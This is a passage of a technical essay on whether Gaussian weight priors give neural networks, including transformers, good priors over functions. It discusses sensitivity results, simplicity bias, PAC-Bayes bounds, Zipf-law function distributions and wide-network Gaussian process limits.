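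Just before normalising, each layer adds a bias vector with D random entries, where D is the width of the network. The magnification is large only if the D entries of the resulting vector are nearly equal. Given everything computed earlier, this requires the bias to land in a thin tube around a particular line, and the probability of that shrinks as the (D − 1)th power of the tube's thickness. In a wide network, this is unlikely to happen at even one of the N + 1 positions. On any given long string, flipping a bit will therefore almost certainly leave the answer unchanged. The probability of an exception also falls so fast with N that its sum over all lengths is finite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, for almost every weight setting there are no exceptions beyond some length.

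The theorem is that, with probability 1, a random transformer with L layers has at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

strings with sensitivity 0 for all sufficiently large N. For a width of 512 and six layers, the exponent is about 37.6. That would be more strings than exist until N reaches about 310, so for such a network the guarantee can't start any earlier, and it may start much later.

To test whether the theorem reflects only how common insensitive functions are, the paper compares a random transformer with a function whose labels come from independent coin flips. Under coin flips, a given string of length N has sensitivity 0 if all N of its neighbours share its label, which has probability 2^(−N). There are 2^N strings, so the expected number with sensitivity 0 is exactly 1 at every length. For large N, the probability of having at least one is about 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. For a random transformer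 that probability is 1, and the number of such strings grows at least polynomially.

### Uniform weights and Gaussian weights

The theorem applies to weights drawn uniformly from a bounded region. Kövér and colleagues prove a Gaussian version of its central step, the claim about a single long string, only for a variance of 1/(20M), where M is the number of weights. Gaussian weights have no upper limit, and the constants in the proof grow very quickly with the weights, so the Gaussian has to be narrow enough to offset that growth. For a model with seven billion weights, the standard deviation is about 0.0000027, roughly 7,500 times smaller than the 0.02 used for OLMo 2. The weight norm is typically about 0.22 regardless of the network's size, compared with 632 in the earlier example. The researchers believe the result extends to Xavier's Gaussian but haven't proved it.

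The limiting statement carries over to a Gaussian of any width. We can divide the space of all weights into countably many boxes and apply the theorem within each one. The exceptional weight settings have zero volume in each box, so they have zero volume overall, and a Gaussian gives zero probability to any set with zero volume. We still lack a rate for realistic Gaussians, that is, the probability of low sensitivity at a particular length.

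Experiments partly fill this gap. The same researchers drew random transformers with two to six layers and a small positive ε, using uniform, standard normal, Xavier uniform and Xavier Gaussian initialisation. They tested 10,000 strings of 100 bits at a time. Under all four schemes, the vast majority of strings had a sensitivity at or near 0, whereas a typical string would have a sensitivity of about 50 if labels were assigned by coin flip. The number of sensitivity-zero strings may therefore grow exponentially with length, much faster than the theorem guarantees.

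### PARITY, FIRST and MAJORITY

For PARITY and FIRST, no string of any length has sensitivity 0, so by the theorem the weights that compute either of them at arbitrarily large lengths have zero volume. The same is true of the parity of any fixed subset of the bits. The theorem doesn't apply to MAJORITY, because only nearly balanced strings are sensitive. With 101 bits, about 84% of all strings have sensitivity 0. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weights computing MAJORITY have positive volume, but they have no proof, since having many insensitive strings might not be enough to guarantee it.

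They call PARITY and FIRST unlearnable at large lengths. For a Bayesian learner this follows directly, because the posterior gives no probability to anything the prior excluded. Applying it to ordinary training also requires assuming that training isn't biased toward such rare weights. In their experiments with 100-bit strings, transformers failed to learn PARITY but learned FIRST and MAJORITY perfectly.

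The theorem is about weights that work at every large length, so the success on FIRST doesn't contradict it. To copy the first bit, the end marker must put most of its attention on position 1. If all other positions have equal scores, position 1 gets a 90% share when its score exceeds theirs by ln(9N), which is 6.8 for 100 bits and 13.7 for 100,000. No fixed setting of the weights can produce a large enough gap for every N, but a gap of 6.8 isn't very hard to produce. Bhattamishra and colleagues likewise found that transformers generalised almost perfectly on the parity of 4 bits out of 40, another function without insensitive strings, while LSTMs overfitted.

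We can therefore infer little about a function's prior probability at a practical length from a zero-volume result about unlimited lengths. The bias against copying is also not a general feature of neural networks, since the three-weight unit is more likely to copy an input than to compute OR. The transformer has difficulty with FIRST because attention has to pick out one position from a growing number as the input gets longer.

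### Favourite tokens

Yes-or-no functions don't capture a language model's choice among thousands of tokens. Li and colleagues fed 2,000 sequences of random tokens into a small untrained model based on GPT-2, with 12 layers and a width of 768, and recorded which of about 50,000 tokens scored highest as the next token for each sequence. The most common top choice came up 58.5 times as often as the most common token in the same number of uniform random picks.

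The MLPs are the main cause. Their nonlinear function, GELU, lets positive values through and mostly blocks negative ones, so the hidden units have a positive average whatever the input. The next matrix turns that average into the same vector for every sequence. Attention then averages over positions, which cancels much of what differs between them and leaves the shared part. Li and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the final vectors of unrelated sequences and found that it was practically 0 in a network with only attention, 0.25 with only MLPs, and 0.46 with both. The favourite token is usually the one whose vector points in the shared direction.

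In further tests with 10,000 sequences each, the most common top choice was a single token that ranked first for 2.6% to 6.75% of sequences in the small GPT-2 models and up to 10.2% in a version with 1.2 billion weights. In a small model based on LLaMA-2, the figure was only 0.06% to 0.09%, compared with the roughly 0.04% expected for the most common token if choices were uniform. The researchers describe the preference for one token as robust across architectures, but it seems to nearly disappear in the LLaMA design. This is probably because LLaMA's MLPs multiply each hidden unit by a second random signal that is as often negative as positive, which would remove most of the shared average.

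Each draw of the weights favours a particular token, but the prior as a whole favours none, because relabelling the tokens leaves the Gaussian unchanged. Under this prior, a token's probabilities in different contexts are correlated, so a learner that often sees a token after some texts will also expect it more after unrelated texts. This is sensible for a language in which some words are common everywhere.

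The preference is also weaker than the 58.5 suggests, because that figure counts top choices, not probabilities. If the entries of the last matrix have a standard deviation of 0.02, the scores in a network of width 768 have a standard deviation of 0.02 × √768, or about 0.55. The highest-scoring of 50,000 tokens then gets only about nine times the average probability. Training masks most of the original preference. Li and colleagues found that after a model had trained on one pass through a large collection of web text, its final-layer activity correlated only weakly with that of its own untrained version.

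### How much depends on the architecture

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, examined which parts of a network make its functions simple when its weights are random. They evaluated random-weight MLPs with two numerical inputs on a grid of points and treated each network's outputs as a grey-scale image. They measured the image's complexity by the frequencies of the waves needed to build it, the order of the polynomials needed to build it, and how well a standard compression algorithm could shrink the list of outputs. The three measures largely agreed.

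Networks with ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, produced simple images at every depth and weight size. With tanh or sine functions, complexity rose steeply as the weights or the number of layers grew. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, lowered complexity, and multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, raised it. Layer normalisation removed the effect of weight size. The number of units per layer did not affect complexity. Most of these experiments drew weights from a uniform distribution, but Gaussian and long-tailed distributions gave similar results.

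Teney and colleagues also built a network whose random functions contain all frequencies equally. Its outputs look like white noise, and it is trainable but practically useless. It resembles the uniform prior over Boolean functions, under which training data give no information about unseen inputs. So the preference for simple functions is a property of particular designs, which researchers presumably kept because they worked.

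In one experiment, an untrained GPT-2 started from one random token and generated 100 more, always choosing the top-scoring token. Across 1,000 random draws of the weights, the resulting sequences were fairly compressible. Replacing GELU with ReLU made them simpler, while tanh and sine made them more complex. However, always choosing the top-scoring token encourages repetition. Text sampled from the network's nearly flat probabilities would be close to random.

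The standard design isn't the best one either. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the nonlinear functions inside a transformer with curves tuned to a particular dataset, then retrained the network from scratch. The tuned designs learned toy tasks such as addition much faster than the standard transformer, and did slightly better on most language and code datasets. Some of the gain could come from easier optimisation rather than a better prior.

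### Typical samples and good predictors

Text sampled from an untrained transformer looks nothing like English, so a Gaussian may seem an odd choice of prior for a model that will be trained on English.

The mixture bound, however, shows that the learner's extra loss relative to a good predictor depends on the prior probability near that predictor, not on what the other draws look like. Suppose a prior gives an excellent model of English a probability of one in a million and gives the rest to models that guess tokens at random. The excellent model's low prior probability adds at most about 20 bits to the learner's total loss. Random guessing among 50,000 tokens loses 15.6 bits per token, so if the excellent model loses 4, the evidence in its favour exceeds 20 bits after two tokens. From then on, the learner predicts almost as well as if it had started with the excellent model.

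A prior can also fail while producing more convincing samples. For example, a prior could contain only models in which each word depends just on the word before it. Its samples could look much more like English than a random transformer's output, but a learner that used it could never pick up longer connections, which would make its predictions worse on every word. Samples from Solomonoff's universal prior, by contrast, would look nothing like English, because its most probable programs are very short.

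The results on random transformers are therefore only indirect evidence about the quality of the prior. They show that some functions are common and that others, such as PARITY on very long strings, are extremely rare. We can't use a sample to find out whether good language models have a probability of 2 to the power of minus a million or minus a trillion, because they would never turn up in either case.

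In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated such a probability for the trained language model Pythia 31M. They moved away from the trained weights in random directions and recorded how far they could go before the model's predictions changed by an average of more than 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) over about 11,000 tokens of text. They measured the change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. From these distances they calculated the probability of the surrounding region under the Gaussian used to initialize the weights.

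In a space with millions of dimensions, a few unusually long directions account for nearly all of the volume. Random directions almost always miss them, so a simple average of the measurements is far too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this problem by favouring directions in which the model appeared insensitive, based on the optimiser's records. They estimated a prior probability of one in 10^360,000,000, equivalent to about 1.2 billion bits.

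The model has about 31 million weights, so this is nearly 39 bits per weight. A common high-precision format uses only 32 bits to store each weight. Either the trained weights lie far out in the Gaussian's tails, or the estimated probability is much too low, or both. Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how accurate their estimate is, but their method is far more likely to underestimate the probability than to overestimate it. It also covers only one region around one setting of the weights, and other settings that compute nearly the same function would add to the probability. Reordering hidden units adds little, since counting every possible order of 1,000 units lowers the bit count by only about 8,500, but very different weights might add far more.

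The estimate also bears on the argument from singular learning theory that unused freedom in the weights raises the prior probability of the trained network's behavior. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the tolerance, the probability changed roughly as the tolerance to the power d/2, where d is the number of weights. This is the exponent expected when every weight matters, so they found no sign of the free directions. They suspect this is because they used KL divergence instead of training loss, or because of the way the Gaussian limits flat directions. The method may also contribute. Along a typical line through the trained weights, the change in predictions grows with the square of the distance, so the distance that stays within the tolerance grows with the tolerance's square root. The calculation raises that distance to the power d, which gives d/2 almost automatically.

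At 39 bits per weight instead of 16, the excess loss calculated earlier for OLMo 2 would rise from 0.028 to 0.067 bits per training token, which is still small. The same researchers' work with image networks is also encouraging. When they deliberately trained a network to fit its training data but generalise badly, its estimated prior probability was lower than that of a normally trained network.

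The relevant quantity for the bound is the total prior probability of all weights that predict about as well as the trained model. Nobody has measured this for a language model, but research on small tasks has made more progress. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) examines how much of a transformer's weight space gives exactly correct answers on two tasks, INDEX and MAJORITY, and how this volume changes as inputs get longer. For INDEX, the analysis identified the components most affected by length and led to an architecture change that improved the model's performance on longer inputs.

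## Does a bias toward simple functions make the prior a good one?

Ard Louis, Chris Mingard, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues, mostly at the University of Oxford, have developed the fullest defence of the prior. They argue that random weights produce simple functions with exponentially higher probability than complex ones, and that the functions behind real data are simple in a similar way. If both claims are true, the functions a learner needs already have a decent share of the prior probability. In *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, Louis (2025) distinguishes this argument from a second hypothesis, that the parameter-function map matters much more than the training method. Louis also grants that a bias towards simplicity doesn't guarantee good predictions unless the data are simple too.

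### Why probable functions have short descriptions

Valle Pérez and colleagues start from a general bound on the outputs of maps with random inputs. For a network with random weights, it states that the probability of a function f satisfies

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on f. The map must have a short description compared with the functions it produces, and many weight settings must give the same function, since otherwise the probabilities couldn't vary.

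Such a bound comes from a counting argument. A short program can specify the architecture and the Gaussian. Given unlimited time, and with the weights rounded to finite precision, it could compute the probability of every function and list the functions from most to least probable. A function with probability p must be among the first 1/p entries, because at most 1/p functions can have probability p or higher. Its position in the list therefore takes about log₂(1/p) bits to write down. The program and the position together fully describe the function, so a function with probability 1/1,000 can be described in about 10 bits plus the fixed length of the program.

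The same argument works for any prior with a short description, including a uniform one. Louis therefore notes that the bound doesn't force a network to be biased. Under a uniform prior, simple functions would lie far below the bound. The evidence that real networks are strongly biased comes from experiments.

Another limitation is that the bound implies that probable functions are simple, whereas the mixture bound requires that good functions not be too improbable. In the three-weight unit, XOR has zero probability despite having a very short description. A partial converse does hold. A random draw will typically land near the upper limit, so the simple functions far below it have little total probability. But a function that someone wants to learn could still be one of them.

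Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, so researchers use substitutes. For a network with seven binary inputs, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote down its outputs on all 128 input strings, in numerical order, and measured how well the resulting string compresses. Their measure, based on the Lempel–Ziv algorithm, counts the distinct patterns needed to build the string and multiplies the count by 7, the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. A constant function scores 7 and the alternating string 0101… scores 21. Some strings score nearly 180, which overstates their complexity, because any 128-bit string can be described in little more than 128 bits.

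Every frequently occurring function had a low complexity score. Probability also fell as complexity rose when the researchers measured complexity by the size of the function's smallest Boolean expression or by measures related to sensitivity. They found the same pattern in a larger image network using the critical sample ratio, the share of inputs that have a close neighbour with a different label.

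### From prior probability to test error

The PAC-Bayes theorem (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") connects prior probability to accuracy on new data. Let P(U) be the total prior probability of all functions that agree with m training labels. In the version that Valle Pérez and colleagues use,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1),

where ε is the average error rate, on new data from the same source, of a function drawn from the posterior. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of training examples. When ε is small, the left side is about equal to ε, so the error is at most roughly the prior cost of fitting the training labels, in natural-log units, divided by their number.

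A function with error rate ε agrees with m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which shrinks exponentially as m grows. If P(U), the prior probability of fitting all the training labels, is much larger than that, most of the posterior probability must be on functions with error rates below ε. −log₂ P(U) is also the Bayesian learner's total log loss on the training labels, which the mixture bound limits.

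The researchers estimated P(U) using the fact that the outputs of a very wide random network on any fixed set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. They trained on 10,000 images from each of three standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR10 (small photographs), and merged each collection's ten classes into two.

| Images | Error, convolutional network | Bound | Error, fully connected network | Bound |
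|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

These bounds imply that, for the convolutional network on MNIST, the prior gave the 10,000 correct labels a probability of about 2 to the power of −2,000, or 0.2 bits per label. A learner that treated labels as coin flips would need 1 bit per label. On CIFAR10 the figure was close to 1 bit, so the bound guarantees almost nothing, though the networks did clearly better than chance. When the researchers randomised a growing share of the labels, the bounds and the actual errors rose together.

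This is better evidence for the prior than the correlations with complexity, because P(U) directly measures how well the prior matches the data and doesn't depend on a definition of "simple". But the theorem covers a learner that samples from its posterior, and it doesn't show that ordinary training does this. It also assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data. The experiments used networks that sort images into two classes, which is very different from predicting text with a transformer.

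### A wider Gaussian can be a worse prior

A correlation between simplicity and success doesn't show that the simplicity bias causes the success, since some other property of the networks might be responsible. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025; preprint 2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested whether the bias is the cause by changing its strength.

They used a fully connected network with seven binary inputs, ten layers of 40 units, and tanh as the nonlinear function, which maps every number to between −1 and 1. When the weights are small, tanh is nearly linear, and the signals from two different inputs stay similar or grow more alike as they pass through the layers. When the weights are large, most units sit close to −1 or 1, and a small difference can flip a unit from one end to the other. Each layer then pushes the two signals further apart until nearly identical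 inputs give unrelated outputs, which physicists call the chaotic regime. Mingard and colleagues show that for infinitely wide networks, every labelling of m inputs becomes equally likely as the depth and the weights also grow without limit, so a Gaussian over weights can become the uniform prior over functions.

The researchers varied σ_w, a number proportional to the standard deviation of the weights, from 1 to 8. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 input strings, with target functions ranging from simple to very complex, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, networks with σ_w = 8 made far more errors than networks with σ_w = 1. On very complex targets, both did badly. With σ_w = 1, the function that training produced most often was typically simpler than the target, while σ_w = 8 usually led to functions more complex than the target.

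Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the wide Gaussian makes the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the average function's probability is only 2^(−128), so a constant function still has a prior probability of only about 2^(−45), compared with about 2^(−6.5) under the narrow Gaussian. The number of functions roughly doubles with each added bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with each added bit, every level of complexity gets about the same total probability, as the researchers observed for σ_w = 1. If it falls more slowly, complex functions get more total probability than simple ones because there are so many more of them, as happened for σ_w = 8.

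In another test, the researchers discarded every learned function whose complexity exceeded a chosen limit. An unbiased learner, which picks at random among the remaining functions that fit, made proportionally more errors as they raised the limit. For the network with σ_w = 1, raising the limit beyond the target's complexity made little difference, because the prior already made complex functions unlikely. In 10,000 training runs on 100 labels, training produced no functions with a complexity above about 70 under the narrow Gaussian, and none below about 70 under the wide one.

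To separate the prior from the data, the researchers predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions without training any. They multiplied the prior probability of each level of complexity, measured on random networks, by the likelihood, which is the chance that a function of that complexity would agree with the training labels. The likelihood depends on the target function and not on the network. For example, a function that is wrong on one input in eight agrees with 64 independently drawn examples with probability (7/8)^64, or about 1 in 5,000. To estimate the likelihood for each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five functions closest to the target. The product closely matched the results of training for both widths, several targets and several amounts of data. Using one function or fifty instead of five made little difference.

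This match suggests that the wide Gaussian did badly at least partly because it is a worse prior. σ_w also sets where training starts, and training may be harder from the wide Gaussian. But if that were the only cause, a calculation based only on the prior and the data shouldn't have predicted the outcome so well.

The pattern also appeared with MNIST and CIFAR10 images, where larger σ_w and more layers increased both the complexity of random networks and the errors of trained ones. Mingard and colleagues couldn't compute the likelihoods for networks of this size, so the evidence here is only a correlation.

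All these priors are Gaussians centred on zero over the weights of the same kind of network, but some are good and others poor, so being Gaussian isn't what makes a prior good. The effect of the prior's width, σ_w, also depends on the architecture. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every weight multiplies the output by a positive number, which leaves every yes-or-no answer unchanged, and Mingard and colleagues found that the prior of their ReLU network hardly depended on σ_w. In a transformer, layer normalisation removes part of the effect, but doubling the query and key matrices still makes the attention scores four times as large, which concentrates attention on fewer positions.

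### A power law, and why its exponent matters

Valle Pérez and colleagues also ranked the functions by how often their random networks produced them. The probability of the function of rank r was close to

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln(2^128)) = 1 / (88.7 r).

This is Zipf's law, which also roughly describes word frequencies in a language, and it fitted with no adjustable parameters. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%, and if it holds for all 2^128 functions, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since even ten billion samples can cover only about the first hundred million ranks.

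Under Zipf's law, the functions between rank r and rank 2r have a total probability of 1/128, whatever r is. That is the even division of probability over levels of complexity that Mingard and colleagues observed. To see what other exponents would do, suppose that probability were proportional to 1/r^α. The prior costs in bits would be:

| Exponent α | Rank 1 | Rank 2^20 | Rank 2^100 |
|---|---|---|---|
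| 0 (uniform) | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 1/2 | 65 | 75 | 115 |
| 1 (Zipf) | 6.5 | 26.5 | 106.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 40.7 | 200.7 |

With an exponent of 1/2, even the most probable function takes 65 bits to encode, so the learner needs dozens of labels before it can settle on a function. With an exponent of 2, the first few functions take very few bits, but the function of rank 2^100 takes more bits than there are labels. Under any prior, the function of rank r takes at least log₂ r bits, because the first r functions are each at least as probable as it is, so its probability is at most 1/r. Zipf's law stays within 6.5 bits of this limit at every rank.

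In *Bounds on learning with power-law priors*, Ridout, Nemenman and colleagues make calculations of this kind and report the same power law for many classifiers that are flexible enough to fit any labels. They argue that a prior with a broader tail fails to generalise, while one with a narrower tail limits how many functions a learner can learn. They conclude that only a prior that follows Zipf's law allows such classifiers to succeed.

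But Zipf's law describes only how much probability each rank gets, not which functions hold the high ranks. Suppose we kept the same list of probabilities but randomly reassigned them to functions. The new prior would still follow the law exactly, but averaged over all possible reassignments, it would predict unseen labels no better than chance. So the right exponent may be necessary, but the prior also needs to give high probability to the right functions.

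### Which functions count as simple

The view that simple functions come first is only as clear as the word "simple". The common measures agree on many functions, but they can disagree sharply. These are the values for some functions of seven bits, where entropy measures how evenly the labels are split between the two values:

| Function | Entropy (bits per label) | Average sensitivity | Shortest description |
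|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | Very short |
| 1 for a single randomly chosen string | 0.07 | 0.11 | Short, plus 7 bits to name the string |
| Copy one bit | 1 | 1 | Short |
| Are two particular bits equal? | 1 | 2 | Short |
| PARITY | 1 | 7 | Short |
| Labels from coin flips | About 1 | About 3.5 | About 128 bits |

PARITY is simple by description length and as complex as possible by sensitivity. By entropy, copying a bit is as complex as flipping coins.

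These differences affect what a learner can learn. Mingard and colleagues recount that a perceptron with inputs of 0 or 1 and no bias term is equally likely to produce every possible number of positive labels, so it favours low entropy. If a learner had only this preference, all functions with the same number of positive labels would be equally likely. After seeing k positive labels among m examples, it would give every unseen input the same probability of being positive, (k + 1)/(m + 2). It would learn how common each label is but ignore the inputs. A preference for low sensitivity is more useful because it leads the learner to expect similar inputs to have the same label.

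Mingard and colleagues found that a function with a short description can still have a low prior probability. With five inputs, they compared the output strings 0011 and 1001, each repeated eight times. The first copies the second-to-last bit, and the second is 1 whenever the last two bits are equal. Both strings are highly regular, but the second never appeared in 100 million random draws of the weights. A network trained on 16 of the 32 inputs generalised less well on the second function, and it did worse than random guessing on PARITY. With seven inputs and 100 of the 128 labels, networks learned both the equality function and PARITY, so enough data can overcome an unfavourable prior.

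Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several other definitions of simplicity, including the number of straight pieces in the boundary between two classes, the frequencies of the waves that make up the function, and the number of weights a network needs to learn it. Paren expects these measures to be highly correlated for most functions, apart from specially constructed ones. That may be true, but researchers who can choose among a dozen measures after seeing which functions networks prefer can easily find one by which those functions are simple. The claim that a bias toward simple functions makes the prior good is informative only if researchers fix the measure in advance and real data also turn out to be simple by that measure. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which measure best captures the regularities of the real world.

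### Tasks on which the bias hurts

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for real tasks on which a different bias works better. They replaced a network's ReLU function with an adjustable curve made of about 50 straight segments. An inner loop trained the weights with the curve fixed, and an outer loop then changed the curve to lower the error on held-out data. Each round started from new random weights, so the curve had to help networks in general, not just one set of weights. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along a straight line between two training examples.

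The new curves brought almost no benefit for image classification. The search arrived at something close to GELU, which many developers already use, when it started from ReLU. The standard bias seems well suited to these tasks.

The researchers then kept the same images but trained the networks to output the class as a single number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven. Accuracy fell, and the tuned curves now clearly helped by letting the networks learn more complex functions. A network that outputs one number has to jump from 3 to 8 between digits that look alike, whereas a classifier gives each digit its own score. The images and their classes hadn't changed, so whether a prior suits a task depends partly on how people encode the task.

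Ordinary networks also did worse than decision trees on most of 16 datasets of tabular data, where a small change in an input, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Networks with tuned curves closed the gap. The best functions were simple for some of these datasets and complex for others, so a general bias towards complexity would not have been better either.

Teney and colleagues (2026) tuned the nonlinear functions in transformers for particular tasks, then trained each tuned design on other tasks to see whether one set of biases can suit them all. Most of the gains disappeared when a design tuned for one algorithmic task was trained on another, except between closely related tasks such as addition with digits in normal and reversed order. Many of the tuned designs did worse than the standard transformer on other tasks. The small gains from tuning on text carried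 over from one text collection to another. The standard transformer's biases thus seem better suited to language than to arithmetic.

One of the algorithmic tasks was to repeat a sequence of tokens. A standard transformer trained on sequences of 2 to 10 tokens failed completely on longer ones. A program that repeats its input is about as short as a program can be, and it works at any length. A learner that favored functions with shorter programs should have chosen it over a rule that works only for the training lengths.

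Paren compared transformers with plain multilayer perceptrons on a harder version of PARITY. The label depends on whether an unknown half of the input bits contains an odd number of ones, and a chosen share of the labels is wrong. Wrong labels affected the transformers less, as one would expect from a strong bias towards simple functions, since memorising random errors takes a complex function. But the transformers performed poorly as the number of bits grew, even with a lot of data. The perceptrons learned the larger parities better and improved steadily with more examples.

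With 20 bits, there are 184,756 ways to choose the relevant half, so specifying the right one takes only 17.5 bits. A learner that knew the labels came from such a rule could identify it from a few dozen correctly labelled examples. Paren's transformers needed far more than that, but the prior may not be the reason. Parities are notoriously hard for methods that improve the weights gradually, because a partly correct guess about the relevant bits gives no advantage. A Bayesian learner does not have this difficulty. In some of Paren's runs, adding examples made the transformer worse, and its accuracy on the training data was also low, so it had failed to fit the data within the allotted steps. The comparison is also uneven, because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the perceptrons and used weight decay and other regularisation that the perceptrons lacked.

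A bias towards simplicity can also do harm even when a network appears to perform well. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a very simple solution to a hard problem is probably a shortcut, a superficial feature that happens to predict the label in the training data. For example, a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them will do well on new pictures from the same source but fail on a picture of a cow on a beach. The PAC-Bayes bound does not protect against this failure, because it only covers new data from the same source as the training data.

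### Good on average

Mingard and colleagues have a reply to most of these cases. They distinguish why large networks generalise at all from how to improve a network that already generalises, and they offer the simplicity bias as an answer to the first question. A tuned curve that improves results on tabular data addresses the second question. Teney and colleagues accept much of this. They regard simplicity as a good prior on average but deny that it is best for every task.

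"On average" needs a distribution of tasks to average over, and the No Free Lunch theorems rule out a plain average over all possible functions. Suppose instead that the world presents function f with probability Q(f). The average prior cost under the network's prior P then exceeds the lowest possible average by

sum over all functions f of Q(f) log₂(Q(f)/P(f)),

which is zero only if P and Q are the same. The reply therefore amounts to the claim that this sum is small, and no theorem about networks can establish that, because Q describes the world. Image benchmarks aren't a neutral sample of Q either. As Teney and colleagues point out, researchers arrived at today's designs by trial and error on popular tasks, so a good match on those tasks is partly the result of selection.

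For a language model, much of the averaging happens within a single training run, since the text contains stories, code, sums and copied passages. Suppose that under a transformer's prior, learning one skill, such as copying long strings, takes a million more bits of evidence than it would under a better prior. Spread over four trillion training tokens, this adds less than a millionth of a bit per token, which barely changes the average loss. But if few training examples require the skill, they may never provide the extra evidence. The model would then have an excellent average loss and still fail whenever it was asked to copy a long string.

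## Is there anything special about the Gaussian shape?

The experiments with wide and narrow Gaussians changed the typical size of the weights but not the shape of their distribution. Even if a network's architecture turns almost any vague distribution over weights into a good function prior, a Gaussian may work no better than, say, a uniform distribution with the same variance. Teney and colleagues found some evidence for this in random networks, where uniform, Gaussian and long-tailed weights all produced functions of similar complexity.

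### Entropy, symmetry and convenience

Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. This is a common defence of the Gaussian, because a prior with more entropy seems to assume less. But the margin is small. With a variance of 1, the entropy is 2.05 bits for a Gaussian, 1.94 for a Laplace distribution (which has a sharper peak and heavier tails) and 1.79 for a uniform one. The result also depends on fixing the variance. If we fix the average absolute size of the weights instead, the Laplace distribution has the greatest entropy, and if we fix their range, the uniform distribution does. Moreover, a large spread over weights doesn't mean a large spread over functions. We shouldn't want the largest possible spread over functions either, because for yes-or-no functions that would be the uniform prior, which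 makes learning impossible.

Another argument for the Gaussian is that it is the only prior that makes the weights independent and has no preferred direction in weight space. Having no preferred direction means that the joint density depends only on the norm of the weight vector. For two weights, the conditions together require p(x)p(y) = g(x² + y²), so log p(x) + log p(y) depends only on x² + y². If the density is smooth, log p(x) must then have the form a − bx², which is the log density of a Gaussian centered at zero.

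But directions in a transformer's weight space are not interchangeable. A rotation that mixes query weights with MLP weights changes the function, and there is no reason to think the old and new functions are equally useful. In the first layer of a fully connected network, rotational symmetry also implies a doubtful assumption about data. The prior over functions stays the same under any rotation of the inputs, which includes shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way. It therefore gives functions that suit ordinary photographs the same probability as functions that suit scrambled ones, although neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to be alike.

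The last argument for the Gaussian is that it is mathematically convenient. Sums of independent Gaussians are Gaussian, and the log density is quadratic, which gives weight decay its simple form. These are good reasons for a mathematician to choose the Gaussian, but they don't bear on whether it predicts text well.

### Why the shape washes out in wide networks

Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, trace the study of very wide random networks to Radford Neal. In 1996 Neal showed that, under certain conditions, a random network with one hidden layer approaches a Gaussian process as the layer widens. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution.

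The output of such a network is

f(x) = (1/√n) × sum over hidden units k of v_k φ(h_k(x)),

where n is the number of hidden units, φ(h_k(x)) is the output of unit k and v_k is its outgoing weight. The terms of the sum are independent and have the same distribution, so by the central limit theorem the scaled sum approaches a Gaussian. Variances and covariances completely determine a Gaussian centred on zero, and here the covariance between the outputs for inputs x and x′ is

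σ_v² × E[φ(h(x)) φ(h(x′))].

The outgoing weights affect the limit only through their variance, σ_v². *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that they don't need to be Gaussian as long as that variance is finite. Weights that are +σ_v or −σ_v with equal probability would give the same limit.

*Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (Hanin, 2021) extended this to fully connected networks of any fixed depth, with general weight distributions. In the first layer, however, the number of inputs stays fixed, so h(x) may be a sum of only a few weights, and the shape of their distribution then affects the covariance. This probably matters little in a language model, whose first weights are the token vectors, because the matrix multiplications that follow sum over thousands of their entries.

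Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, proved that the distance between a finite network and its Gaussian limit shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width, for weights with enough finite moments. Making a network four times as wide halves this bound. The guarantee still holds if depth grows with width, as long as depth grows no faster than the cube root of the logarithm of the width. By that rule, going from a width of a thousand to a million allows about 26% more layers. In special cases, Celli obtains much better bounds that depend on the ratio of depth to width. *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks* (2024) reports that the outputs of random networks have a complex non-Gaussian distribution when depth grows in proportion to width.

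### Attention is different, but not because of the weights

*Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) explains why the usual proof fails for attention. An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions, and the number of positions doesn't grow with the width. With the standard scaling, which divides each score by the square root of the dimension of the query and key vectors, the scores stay random however wide the network gets. Every entry of the head's output depends on these same random scores.

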